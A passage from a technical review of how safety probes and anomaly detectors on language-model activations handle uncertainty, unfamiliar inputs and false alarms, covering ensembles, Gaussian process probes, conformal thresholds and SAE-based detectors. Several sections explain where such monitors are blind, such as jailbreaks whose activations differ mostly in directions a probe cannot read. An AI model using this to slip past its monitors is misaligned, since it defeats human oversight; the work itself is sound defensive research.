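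Uncertainty from ambiguous cases is called aleatory, and uncertainty from a lack of similar examples is called epistemic. If someone asks a chatbot for the lethal dose of a medicine, the uncertainty is aleatory, because the request may come from a nurse or a poisoner and more training data would not reveal which. If a harmful request is written in a cipher that was absent from the probe's training data, the uncertainty is epistemic. An operator may want to review both requests, but an alarm for new attacks needs to detect the epistemic kind.

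### A confident verdict far from the training data

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The harmful training examples lie near (1, 0) and the harmless ones near (−1, 0). Training gives a probe with a logit of 4x₁.

- At (1, 0), among the harmful examples, the logit is 4 and the probe is 98% sure.
- At (0, 0), midway between the two groups, the logit is 0 and the probability is 50%.
- At (1, 10), far from every training example, the logit is still 4 and the probe is still 98% sure.
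- At (5, 0), also far from every example, the logit is 20 and the probability is above 99.9999%.

A linear probe's logit depends on its weight vector w and only on where an activation lies along w. Moving the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the logit, and moving it further from the decision boundary along w pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, an input can become stranger in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the probability. A probability near one half therefore marks the border between the two classes, which may be far from the edge of the training data.

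A probe's uncertainty is therefore a reasonable guide to hard cases. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. They ran a linear safety probe at each step and counted the steps at which its logit was close to zero. The probe's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 10 to 14 points lower on passages with at least one such step. It was up to about 30 points lower on passages with the most such steps than on those with the fewest. The logit's distance from zero also predicted the probe's errors better than the language model's uncertainty about its next words did. The probe makes more mistakes near its decision boundary, as any well-calibrated probe should, but these results don't show that unfamiliar inputs end up there.

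### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of probes trained on different samples of the data, or from different random starting points. If its members disagree about a case, the training data have not settled the answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard way of separating this from ambiguity:

H(average p) = average H(p) + disagreement

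H is again the entropy, which is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. If two probes both give 50%, the total is 0.69 and all of it is ambiguity. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but each probe's entropy is 0.06, so the remaining 0.63 is disagreement.

In the example above, an ensemble may nevertheless agree at (1, 10). Developers usually regularise probes, meaning that they penalise large weights during training. Since x₂ hardly varies in the training data, it is useless for separating the classes, and the penalty pushes its weight towards zero in every member. Three members might have these logits:

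| Member | Logit | Probability at (1, 0) | Probability at (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8x₁ | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| B | 4x₁ + 0.02x₂ | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| C | 4.2x₁ − 0.02x₂ | 98.5% | 98.2% |

The members agree as closely at (1, 10) as they do among the training examples. They were trained on similar data with the same penalty, so they make the same error there.

Without the penalty, the members can disagree. If x₂ is always exactly 0 in the training data, training never changes its weight, so each member keeps the random weight it started with. Starting weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give logits of 9, 4 and −1 at (1, 10), or probabilities of 99.99%, 98% and 27%. This disagreement is appropriate because the data contain no information about x₂. At (5, 0), however, even these members agree, because x₂ is 0 and its weight has no effect.

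*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit for ensembles of whole language models. Disagreement among the members shows only the "visible" part of their epistemic uncertainty and misses any error they all share. It also shrinks slowly as the models grow, by 17% to 37% for a tenfold increase in size, according to the published range of exponents.

### Gaussian process probes

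A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over the possible ways to assign a logit to every activation. Before training, it allows a wide range of logits everywhere. Each labelled example narrows the range at its own location and at similar ones. A function called the kernel, k(a, a′), defines how similar two activations are. For a new activation a and a set of training activations A, the variance that remains in the logit is

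variance(a) = k(a, a) − k(a, A) K⁻¹ k(A, a)

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training activations, plus an allowance for noisy labels. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the part of it the training examples remove. Their difference is a residual in much the same sense as in earlier sections, and it is separate from the probability the probe assigns to "harmful".

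The result depends heavily on the kernel. A distance-based kernel such as k = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two activations, falls quickly towards zero as d grows. The training examples nearest to (1, 10) are 10 away, so their similarity to it is e⁻⁵⁰. They remove almost none of the uncertainty, and the probability returns to 50%.

Wang and colleagues use a different kernel in their probe, adding a 1 to the end of every activation and taking the cosine of the angle between the results. The next table compares the two kernels on the example, assuming enough training examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to settle the logit there.

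| Activation | Single linear probe | Uncertainty left, angle kernel | Uncertainty left, distance kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 0), midway | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| (1, 10), far away | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| (5, 0), far away | over 99.9999% | 0% | 100% |

The angle kernel flags the case at (1, 10) but misses the one at (5, 0) because it still models the logit as a straight line, and two points determine a line however far it extends. Only the distance kernel treats both remote cases as unknown, so its alarms are as vulnerable to benign novelty as those based on Mahalanobis distance.

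A probe that uses distances may still not indicate when an activation is far from all its labelled examples. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) detects jailbreaks and planted instructions by finding the labelled activations most similar to a new one and calculating what share of them are malicious. At (5, 0), all of the nearest neighbours would come from the harmful group, so the vote would be unanimous even though none of them is close. To detect this, an operator would have to record the distance to the neighbours as well as their labels.

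### Tests of the Gaussian process probe

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the probe separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In one demonstration, it learned to recognise rabbits from the activations of an image model. After one picture of a rabbit, it gave a second rabbit a 96% probability of being a rabbit. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to 60%. The probe's confidence in its estimate, which it reports separately, rose with every example, while the probability went up and down. The most extreme probability, 96%, was therefore based on the least evidence.

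They then flipped half of the positive labels in a set of simple computer-generated images, so that the correct probability for those images was 50%. The Gaussian process probe's estimates clustered around 50% once it had enough examples. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each on a random resample of the data. With eight or more examples, the ensemble gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. It also appeared surer with two examples than with more, and the researchers call it "confidently ignorant".

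Finally, they used the remaining variance to detect unfamiliar inputs. One test mixed 1,024 of the computer-generated images with 1,024 images of random noise. Others used ten pairs of everyday categories, such as cats and dogs, with 128 familiar photographs and 128 noise images for each pair. The probe performed about as well as the best of four alternatives, which included Mahalanobis distance and the ensemble.

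Uncertainty did flag the shift here, but the shift was easy to detect because random noise looks nothing like a photograph. The experiments included no text or attacks. A jailbreak is made of ordinary words and may differ only slightly from harmless prompts.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a probe's scores into a set of plausible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) describes the usual method.

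1. Set aside n labelled calibration examples that the probe has not trained on.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these scores and choose an acceptable error rate α. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label whose own score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 70% to enter the set. A case that the probe rates 98% likely to be harmful gets the single label "harmful", and a case it rates 60% likely gets no label. If the probe is weaker and q is 0.55, a label needs a probability of only 45%, so a case rated 52% likely to be harmful gets both labels. An empty set or a set with both labels signals that the probe is uncertain.

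The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the calibration examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. An attacker who looks for inputs that fool the probe breaks this assumption, as do changes in users or tasks. The method also has the probe's blind spots. At (1, 10), the probe in the example gives 98%, so the set contains one label and raises no alarm.

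Ashok and May used probes to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would do before it wrote anything. They chose the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the probe's validation predictions were right. This is simpler than the recipe above, and the same guarantee does not automatically cover it. On a mix of malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, the probe was confident about 83% of cases and over 90% accurate on those. However, it was predicting whether the model would refuse, so a confident prediction of "will answer" could come from a harmless request or a successful jailbreak.

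Their tests on unfamiliar data are less encouraging for an alarm. When the probe was confident about the model's eventual answer, the system skipped the written reasoning and returned the probe's prediction. On familiar datasets, this cut computation by an average of 65%, and accuracy rose slightly. On datasets held out of both training and calibration, it cut computation by 81%, and accuracy fell by 2.3%. The system thus seems to have skipped the reasoning more often on unfamiliar data, where an uncertainty alarm should make it do so less often, although the second test covered only two of the five tasks. In another experiment, probes that read the early tokens of a question were close to random, yet slightly more confident than probes that read the later ones.

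Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how far the false alarm rate of a calibrated threshold can drift from its target. The probe monitored an AI agent based on Qwen2.5 7B in AgentDojo, a test environment where attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Gao used 100 calibration cases to set a threshold that should have raised a false alarm on at most 10% of cases. On 75 cases built from different user tasks, it raised 14 false alarms (18.7%). If these cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result this bad.

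Some calibration methods at least show when they cannot support a target. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared three methods on probes that predict failures in robot-control models. None kept its formal guarantee on unseen tasks. Still, one of them, Learn-then-Test, met its targets in far more runs than the other two, and it set no threshold when it could not support the target.

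### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

Li and colleagues argue that better measures of uncertainty would not solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, so its uncertainty is about which of those labels is right. An alarm has to detect whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane has the feature the classifier uses to recognise dogs.

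They tested this on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that uncertainty could be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. The classifiers were unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, because these have more than one right label. Uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

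Li and colleagues got a similar result with a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted over 95% of examples from one new dataset, SNLI, and over 92% from a second. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so a confident answer there may well be correct even though the data are new.

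They object that ensembles and similar methods lose their epistemic uncertainty as training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. With more examples, fewer settings of the weights fit the data, until all plausible classifiers make the same predictions on every input. They trained a final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the uncertainty in its weights. As they added data, the layer became worse at detecting other classes, and its performance approached that of a single classifier.

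This objection does not apply to every probe. With the distance kernel, adding examples near (1, 0) and (−1, 0) does not change the uncertainty at (1, 10), however many are added. But a distance-based probe relies on the activations, which may not distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. In another of their experiments, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by the Mahalanobis distance of their activations. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped, and no measure of distance can separate overlapping cases. A large language model's activations are much richer, since the model has learned to predict all kinds of text, but they may still fail to separate some attacks from harmless use.

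Training a classifier to be unsure about unusual examples can also make it less accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, this training improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, provide some of the best evidence on how reliable a safety probe's probabilities are on new data. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's response could lead to serious harm. They used only synthetic conversations for training, then tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

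The probes ranked the new conversations well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. The probes' probabilities were less reliable than their rankings. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the conversations it scores at 0.7 really are high-stakes. On most datasets, the true share was higher than the score, so the probes underestimated how likely a conversation was to be high-stakes. Calibration was worst on two datasets. One was small, which may explain the result, but the other was the mental health collection, which the researchers had not used at all during development. Most of the language models tested as monitors were also poorly calibrated.

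Because of this, McKenzie and colleagues treated the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty. They passed the conversations with scores closest to the median to a second monitor. The combination usually did better than the probe alone, which suggests these conversations were hard for the probe.

The median works in their test because half of the conversations in each dataset were high-stakes, which is not true of ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes and the probe ranks all of them in its top 2,000, none of them are among the 1,000 closest to the median. An operator would have to use labelled examples to find the range where the probe is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend their selection rule for deployment.

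Other studies found larger losses on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained on the same synthetic conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data. On Anthropic-HH, one of the six datasets above, every probe lost between 0.20 and 0.28. The attention-based one fell to 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' attention-based probe. The later study suggests that using a smaller language model may explain the gap. But McKenzie and colleagues lost only 0.03 on average when they switched from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, so there may be other causes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) also reports a drop for a harmfulness detector that reads attention heads. Its AUROC was about 0.98 on familiar data, but its lowest AUROC among nine new domains averaged 0.60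 across random choices of heads.

### Attacks that leave a probe confident

There is little direct evidence that a probe's uncertainty catches attacks. Wang and colleagues used random noise as the unfamiliar input, Liu and colleagues predicted a probe's errors, and McKenzie and colleagues selected hard conversations. A direct test would be to train a probe on all but one kind of attack, find the held-out attacks it misclassifies as harmless, and count how many of those an uncertainty alarm catches at a low false positive rate. The test would also need harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind for comparison.

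Some evidence suggests that measures based on the probe's own score will work poorly. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that safety probes had missed on three language models. The activations of these jailbreaks differed on average from those of harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% of the difference, measured by its squared length, lay in directions that the probe could read. If the probe can read so little of the difference, the difference will barely affect its probability or anything calculated from that probability alone. A distance measure on the full activation could still respond to the other 96% or more.

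Handwritten prompts produced both false positives and false negatives in McKenzie and colleagues' probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It could miss a harmful request that advocated "responsible money laundering", or one that followed a harmless request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The researchers report these errors and do not give the probe's confidence. But none of the prompts contains unusual language, and a probe that relies on words such as "emergency" and "responsible" has been trained on many examples of both. Its uncertainty would rise only if it detected that the words were being used in an unfamiliar way.

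## Setting the threshold and testing for benign novelty

Turning any of these scores into an alarm requires a threshold. Operators usually set it by scoring a sample of harmless traffic and picking a value that only a small share of the sample, such as 5%, exceeds. The resulting false positive rate holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. Benign novelty is harmless traffic that does not resemble it, and it can raise the rate many times over.

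### Detectors fitted to safe examples

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each answer, so their detectors run on an exchange only after the answer is complete. Many of the roughly 206,000 safe examples in each model's reference data were mathematics problems, programming tasks, exam questions and everyday instructions. The rest, which included the model's own refusals of attacks, came from the harmless parts of the three collections that also supplied the unsafe test cases.

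Both detectors use an SAE trained on the safe examples. They compare a new case only with the nearest cluster of those examples, so program code, for instance, can be judged against other code.

- The distance detector keeps the features that are most often active on safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. Its score is the sum of the differences between their strengths in the new case and the cluster's averages.
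- The reconstruction detector learns which features each cluster needs to rebuild its activations, and on four of the models it also adjusts the SAE slightly for each cluster. Its score is the size of the remaining error.

The unsafe test set had about 314,000 examples per model in three categories: requests for harmful content, toxic language, and attacks generated by eight methods. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, both averaged over the categories.

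| Model | Distance detector | Reconstruction detector | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 (67.5%) | 0.896 (68.5%) | 0.993 (96.4%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 (45.7%) | 0.912 (45.0%) | 0.972 (90.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 (42.9%) | 0.917 (58.1%) | 0.993 (95.7%) |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 (53.5%) | 0.919 (71.9%) | 0.990 (94.8%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 (26.4%) | 0.904 (64.2%) | 0.983 (94.2%) |
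| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 (28.7%) | 0.794 (35.9%) | 0.982 (87.6%) |

The distance detector had its highest AUROC on Llama 3, but it caught far more unsafe cases on Ministral. The SAE gave only a modest advantage over older methods. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the raw activations reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the five larger models and was the best label-free method on two of them.

These figures are probably close to a best case. Chen and colleagues chose most of the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to calculate, and the settings made a large difference. On Ministral, the distance detector reached 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, keeping 50 features instead of 400 lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.38. They did not tune the layer this way, but on Llama 3 the AUROC against the attacks was 0.956 at layer 25, which they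 used, and 0.799 at layer 24. An operator with only safe data could easily have picked one of the worse settings.

### Harmless text of an unfamiliar kind

The harmless cases in that test came from the same collections as the reference data. Chen and colleagues then added about 54,000 harmless examples from two unfamiliar collections. One was HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, and the other contained ordinary requests for an AI assistant's help. They kept the threshold at the value that flagged 5% of the familiar safe examples.

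| Model | Distance detector's AUROC with unfamiliar text included | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% |

An operator who had measured a false positive rate of 5% would have flagged between 12% and 92% of this text. The operator could not have predicted the difference between GPT-oss and Qwen2 from the safe data.

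AUROC fell partly because of the unfamiliar text and partly because this test weighted the unsafe categories differently. The main results gave the three categories equal weight, whereas this test pooled all the unsafe examples, so the largest category counted most. On Llama 3, the distance detector caught 13.7% of the pooled examples, compared with the category average of 45.7%. The unfamiliar text cannot explain that drop, because it was not used to set the threshold. The share of unfamiliar text flagged is therefore a cleaner measure than AUROC of how benign novelty affects the detector.

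Chen and colleagues warn that an operator may respond to false alarms by loosening the threshold, which also lets more unsafe cases through. On models where harmless novelty scores higher than most attacks, no single threshold would help.

### A correction for each cluster

Part of the problem is that scores mean different things in different clusters. On Llama 3, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe examples. In 71 of them, the threshold was higher than every safe score, so the detector raised no false alarms. In seven others, it was lower than the median safe score, so the detector flagged more than half of the safe examples.

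Chen and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the score s separately in each cluster c:

corrected score = a_c × s + b_c

They fitted a_c and b_c by logistic regression, which converts the corrected score into a probability that the case is unsafe. Using the same pair for every cluster, with a positive multiplier, would keep all cases in the same order, so the AUROC and detection rate would not change. Separate pairs can reverse the order of two cases, as in this invented example.

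| Case | Cluster | Raw score | Corrected score | Probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless description of a scene | A | 50 | 0.1 × 50 − 8 = −3 | 5% |
| Harmful answer | B | 30 | 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2 | 88% |

The correction works because unsafe cases and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fall in different clusters. Each model had between 50 and 200 clusters. In every model, two to nine of them held half of the unsafe cases, and one to three others held half of the unfamiliar harmless text.

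The researchers fitted the correction on 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. Many clusters had few or no labelled examples, so the researchers pulled each cluster's values towards those fitted on all clusters together. Clusters without labels kept the shared values.

| Model | AUROC after correction | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged | Pooled unsafe cases caught, before and after |
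|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.973 | 1.2% | 5.1%, 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.978 | 1.5% | 13.7%, 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.985 | 0.3% | 0.0%, 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.969 | 4.1% | 29.5%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.962 | 2.6% | 0.4%, 68.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.986 | 0.2% | 0.0%, 97.0% |

The reconstruction detector did slightly better still on most models, with an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.990. As few as about ten labelled examples of each kind raised the distance detector's AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89. The supervised probe reached 0.95 to 0.98 on the same test.

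These gains require examples of what the detector is looking for, so the method loses its main advantage of not needing any. The corrected detector is a small classifier whose inputs are a cluster and an anomaly score. It can learn a negative a_c, which makes it flag cases unusually close to the centre of their cluster. Chen and colleagues allow this because in some clusters the unsafe cases were closer to the centre than the safe ones, the opposite of what a residual method assumes.

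The labelled harmless text also came from the same two collections as the test text, so by then the test text was no longer novel. The results show that an operator can easily repair the detector for a known kind of harmless traffic, but not how the corrected detector would treat a third kind. A stricter test would fit the correction with HellaSwag and measure false alarms on the requests for help, then swap the two. Li and colleagues argue that training on examples of outliers does not fix detectors that wrongly treat distance as novelty, which is a reason to expect some trouble on this test.

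### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even on familiar traffic, a false positive rate of 5% produces mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. On Llama 3, the distance detector caught 45.7% of harmful cases at that rate. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, a detector with the same performance would flag about 46 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones.

- It catches 100 × 0.457 ≈ 46 harmful prompts.
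- It flags 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 harmless ones.

Only 0.9% of the alarms are genuine, so a reviewer would read about 110 for each real case. The general rule is

odds that an alarm is genuine = odds that a prompt is harmful × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds are 1/999 × 0.457/0.05, or about 1 to 109. Lowering the false positive rate can keep improving these odds, whereas raising the true positive rate can help only up to a point because it cannot exceed 100%.

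| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance detector, 5% false positives | 46 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| Supervised probe, 5% false positives | 91 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Imaginary detector that catches 45.7% at 0.1% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

If a tenth of the harmless prompts were unfamiliar, the number of false alarms would rise to about 6,000 at the rate for Llama 3 and about 10,700 at the rate for Gemma.

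Neglecting the rarity of attacks is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, arguing that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still have no clear idea how low the rate must be, and recommends studying false alarms as closely as detections. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than expected, a result later traced to the same fallacy. The paper favors having analysts review the alarms over using a stricter detector that might miss real attacks, but this works only while the analysts can keep up.

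### Thresholds on long texts

If tokens are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per token gives a text of 1,000 tokens about a 63% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To keep that chance at 1% per text, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 100,000. For a text of a million tokens, it would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

Real tokens are not independent, because an odd passage tends to raise several neighbouring scores together. This makes the true rate lower than the formula suggests, but it can still be very high. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on harmless coding prompts with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. One design that took the highest token scores flagged 82% of them, compared with 1.1% of short prompts. A probe that simply averaged the scores of all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the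 attacks hidden in long prompts. The researchers selected a design that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar remedy in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for a probe that Anthropic built to monitor its Claude models as they write. They average the probe's output over 16 tokens in training, and in use they apply a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This prevents a single token with an unusually high score from stopping a whole answer. Whichever method an operator uses, counting false alarms on complete texts of realistic length is safer than calculating them from a rate per token.

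### How much harmless data a threshold needs

A strict threshold depends on very few prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold for 5% false positives depends on the 50 highest scores, while one for 0.1% depends on a single prompt. An operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below 0.1%. These prompts must be separate from the reference data, which the explaining model was fitted to, and from the data used to report the detection rate.

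Chen and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments and read the 5% threshold off the test data, but they prove a guarantee for operators who do it. If m separate safe examples set the threshold, then with probability 1 − δ the true false positive rate exceeds its target by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 6.4% when the target is 5%. This margin is too wide to be useful for a target of 0.1%. The guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, no longer holds when new cases come from a different source.

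The source of the benign data used to set a threshold matters in practice. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, two systems set this way refused only 0.073% and 0.038%. Gao's agent monitor exceeded its target, with a false-alarm rate of 18.7% instead of 10%.

An operator can also choose the threshold by weighting each kind of error according to how serious it is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. With one dataset of each kind, and ignoring the cybersecurity questions, a looser threshold that flags another 0.5% of ordinary traffic is worth using only if it catches at least another 5% of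 attacks. The weights make the operator's priorities explicit, so others can dispute them.

Traffic changes, so the threshold needs repeated checks. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a check for a safety classifier that the operator has retrained after such a change. The operator labels 300 recent cases, then uses half to refit a monitoring probe and half to calibrate it. The operator accepts the result only if the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases blocked both stay within five percentage points of their launch values, which were 81% and 1.9%. This tolerance is reasonable for the first rate but loose for the second, since it would accept blocking up to 6.9% of harmless cases.

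### Testing with matched harmless cases

A detector that separates attacks from everyday chat may be responding to the topic or the phrasing. The best harmless test cases are therefore as similar to the attacks as possible in everything but the harm. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of these questions, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security.

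Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made closer matches by rewriting the attacks. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then tested probes trained to separate malicious from ordinary prompts. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of the original prompts but only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones, so they classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the attacks' phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

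These were supervised probes, but a residual detector can fail the same way if its reference data contain few commands or blunt questions. A test for this failure needs three groups of harmless text: familiar text, unfamiliar text on ordinary subjects, and attacks rewritten to be harmless. If only the rewritten attacks trigger the detector, it is probably responding to the form of the attacks, but if the unfamiliar text does too, it is responding to novelty in general. Reports should give the false-alarm rate for each group separately, because an average would hide this difference.

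### Testing for shortcuts and unfamiliar attacks

Some shortcuts are easier to find by regression. The operator takes normal cases and predicts the score from properties that have nothing to do with harm:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ log(length) + β₂ ‖x‖ + β₃ position + β_language

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector, position is the scored token's place in the text, and each language has its own constant. If these properties predict the score well, much of the alarm's behaviour is unrelated to attacks. The operator can then score only the excess over the prediction, as with SAE error, which Engels and colleagues could largely predict from the activation. In this invented example, the expected score is 2 plus 0.01 per token.

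| Text | Tokens | Score | Expected score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless report | 800 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The raw score ranks the harmless report as more suspicious, and the excess reverses the order. But if attacks tend to be long, correcting for length removes some of the signal, so the operator should compare the two scores on known attacks.

The false positive rate also needs to be measured separately for each language, because frequent false alarms in a rarely used language barely change the overall rate. If 2% of the traffic is in a language in which the detector flags 60% of harmless prompts, as a perplexity filter might, the overall rate rises by only about 1.2 percentage points.

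A complicated detector should also beat a simple one. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, on the same data as their probes. Its accuracy was above 95% in most tests, compared with over 98% for the probes, so most of the probes' performance on familiar data could be achieved without access to the network. Suitable baselines for a residual detector are text length, perplexity and a word-frequency model fitted to the same reference data. Another easy check is to change an irrelevant detail, as EleutherAI did when it renamed Alice and Bob.

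The final test should use types of attack that played no part in building the detector, including the choice of layer, settings, threshold and any correction. Each of these choices can adapt a nominally label-free detector to known attacks. When Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on one collection of malicious prompts and tested them on two others, the probes caught at most 43% and sometimes almost none. Fomin's probes lost much less performance on held-out datasets, perhaps because they were trained on 17 datasets at once and measured by AUROC, which does not depend on a fixed threshold. Operators should also test a detector against attackers who know about it, because good results on a fixed test set do not carry over to such attackers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

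### Responses to an alarm

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. The table gives rough limits. The limits for a second check and for blocking follow the rates that Cunningham and colleagues report, and the other two are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable false positive rate | False alarms in 100,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
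| Log the case | Storage and some loss of privacy | 5% or more | 5,000 or more |
| Run a second check | Extra computation | 5% to 10% | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Ask a person to review it | Several minutes of work | 0.3%, if three reviewers read 100 cases each | 300 |
| Block the answer | A user loses legitimate help | 0.05% to 0.1% | 50 to 100 |

Logging suits a weak signal because an operator can combine several alarms from one account. At a false positive rate of 5%, a user who sends ten harmless prompts would trigger five or more alarms about six times in 100,000, if the alarms were independent. Benign novelty violates that assumption. If a harmless user always writes in an unfamiliar style, and their prompts raise alarms at the 62% rate measured on Gemma, ten prompts would trigger five or more alarms about 87% of the time. Repeated alarms may therefore mean only that a user is unusual.

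A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers a second check that sees only the flagged cases. If the two checks' errors are independent, their true positive rates multiply, and so do their false positive rates. Suppose the second check catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 46 hits and 4,995 false alarms in the earlier example, about 41 and 50 would remain, so 45% of the final alarms would be genuine. If the second check always repeats the first one's mistakes, it removes none of the false alarms. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model come close to repeating each other's mistakes in this way.

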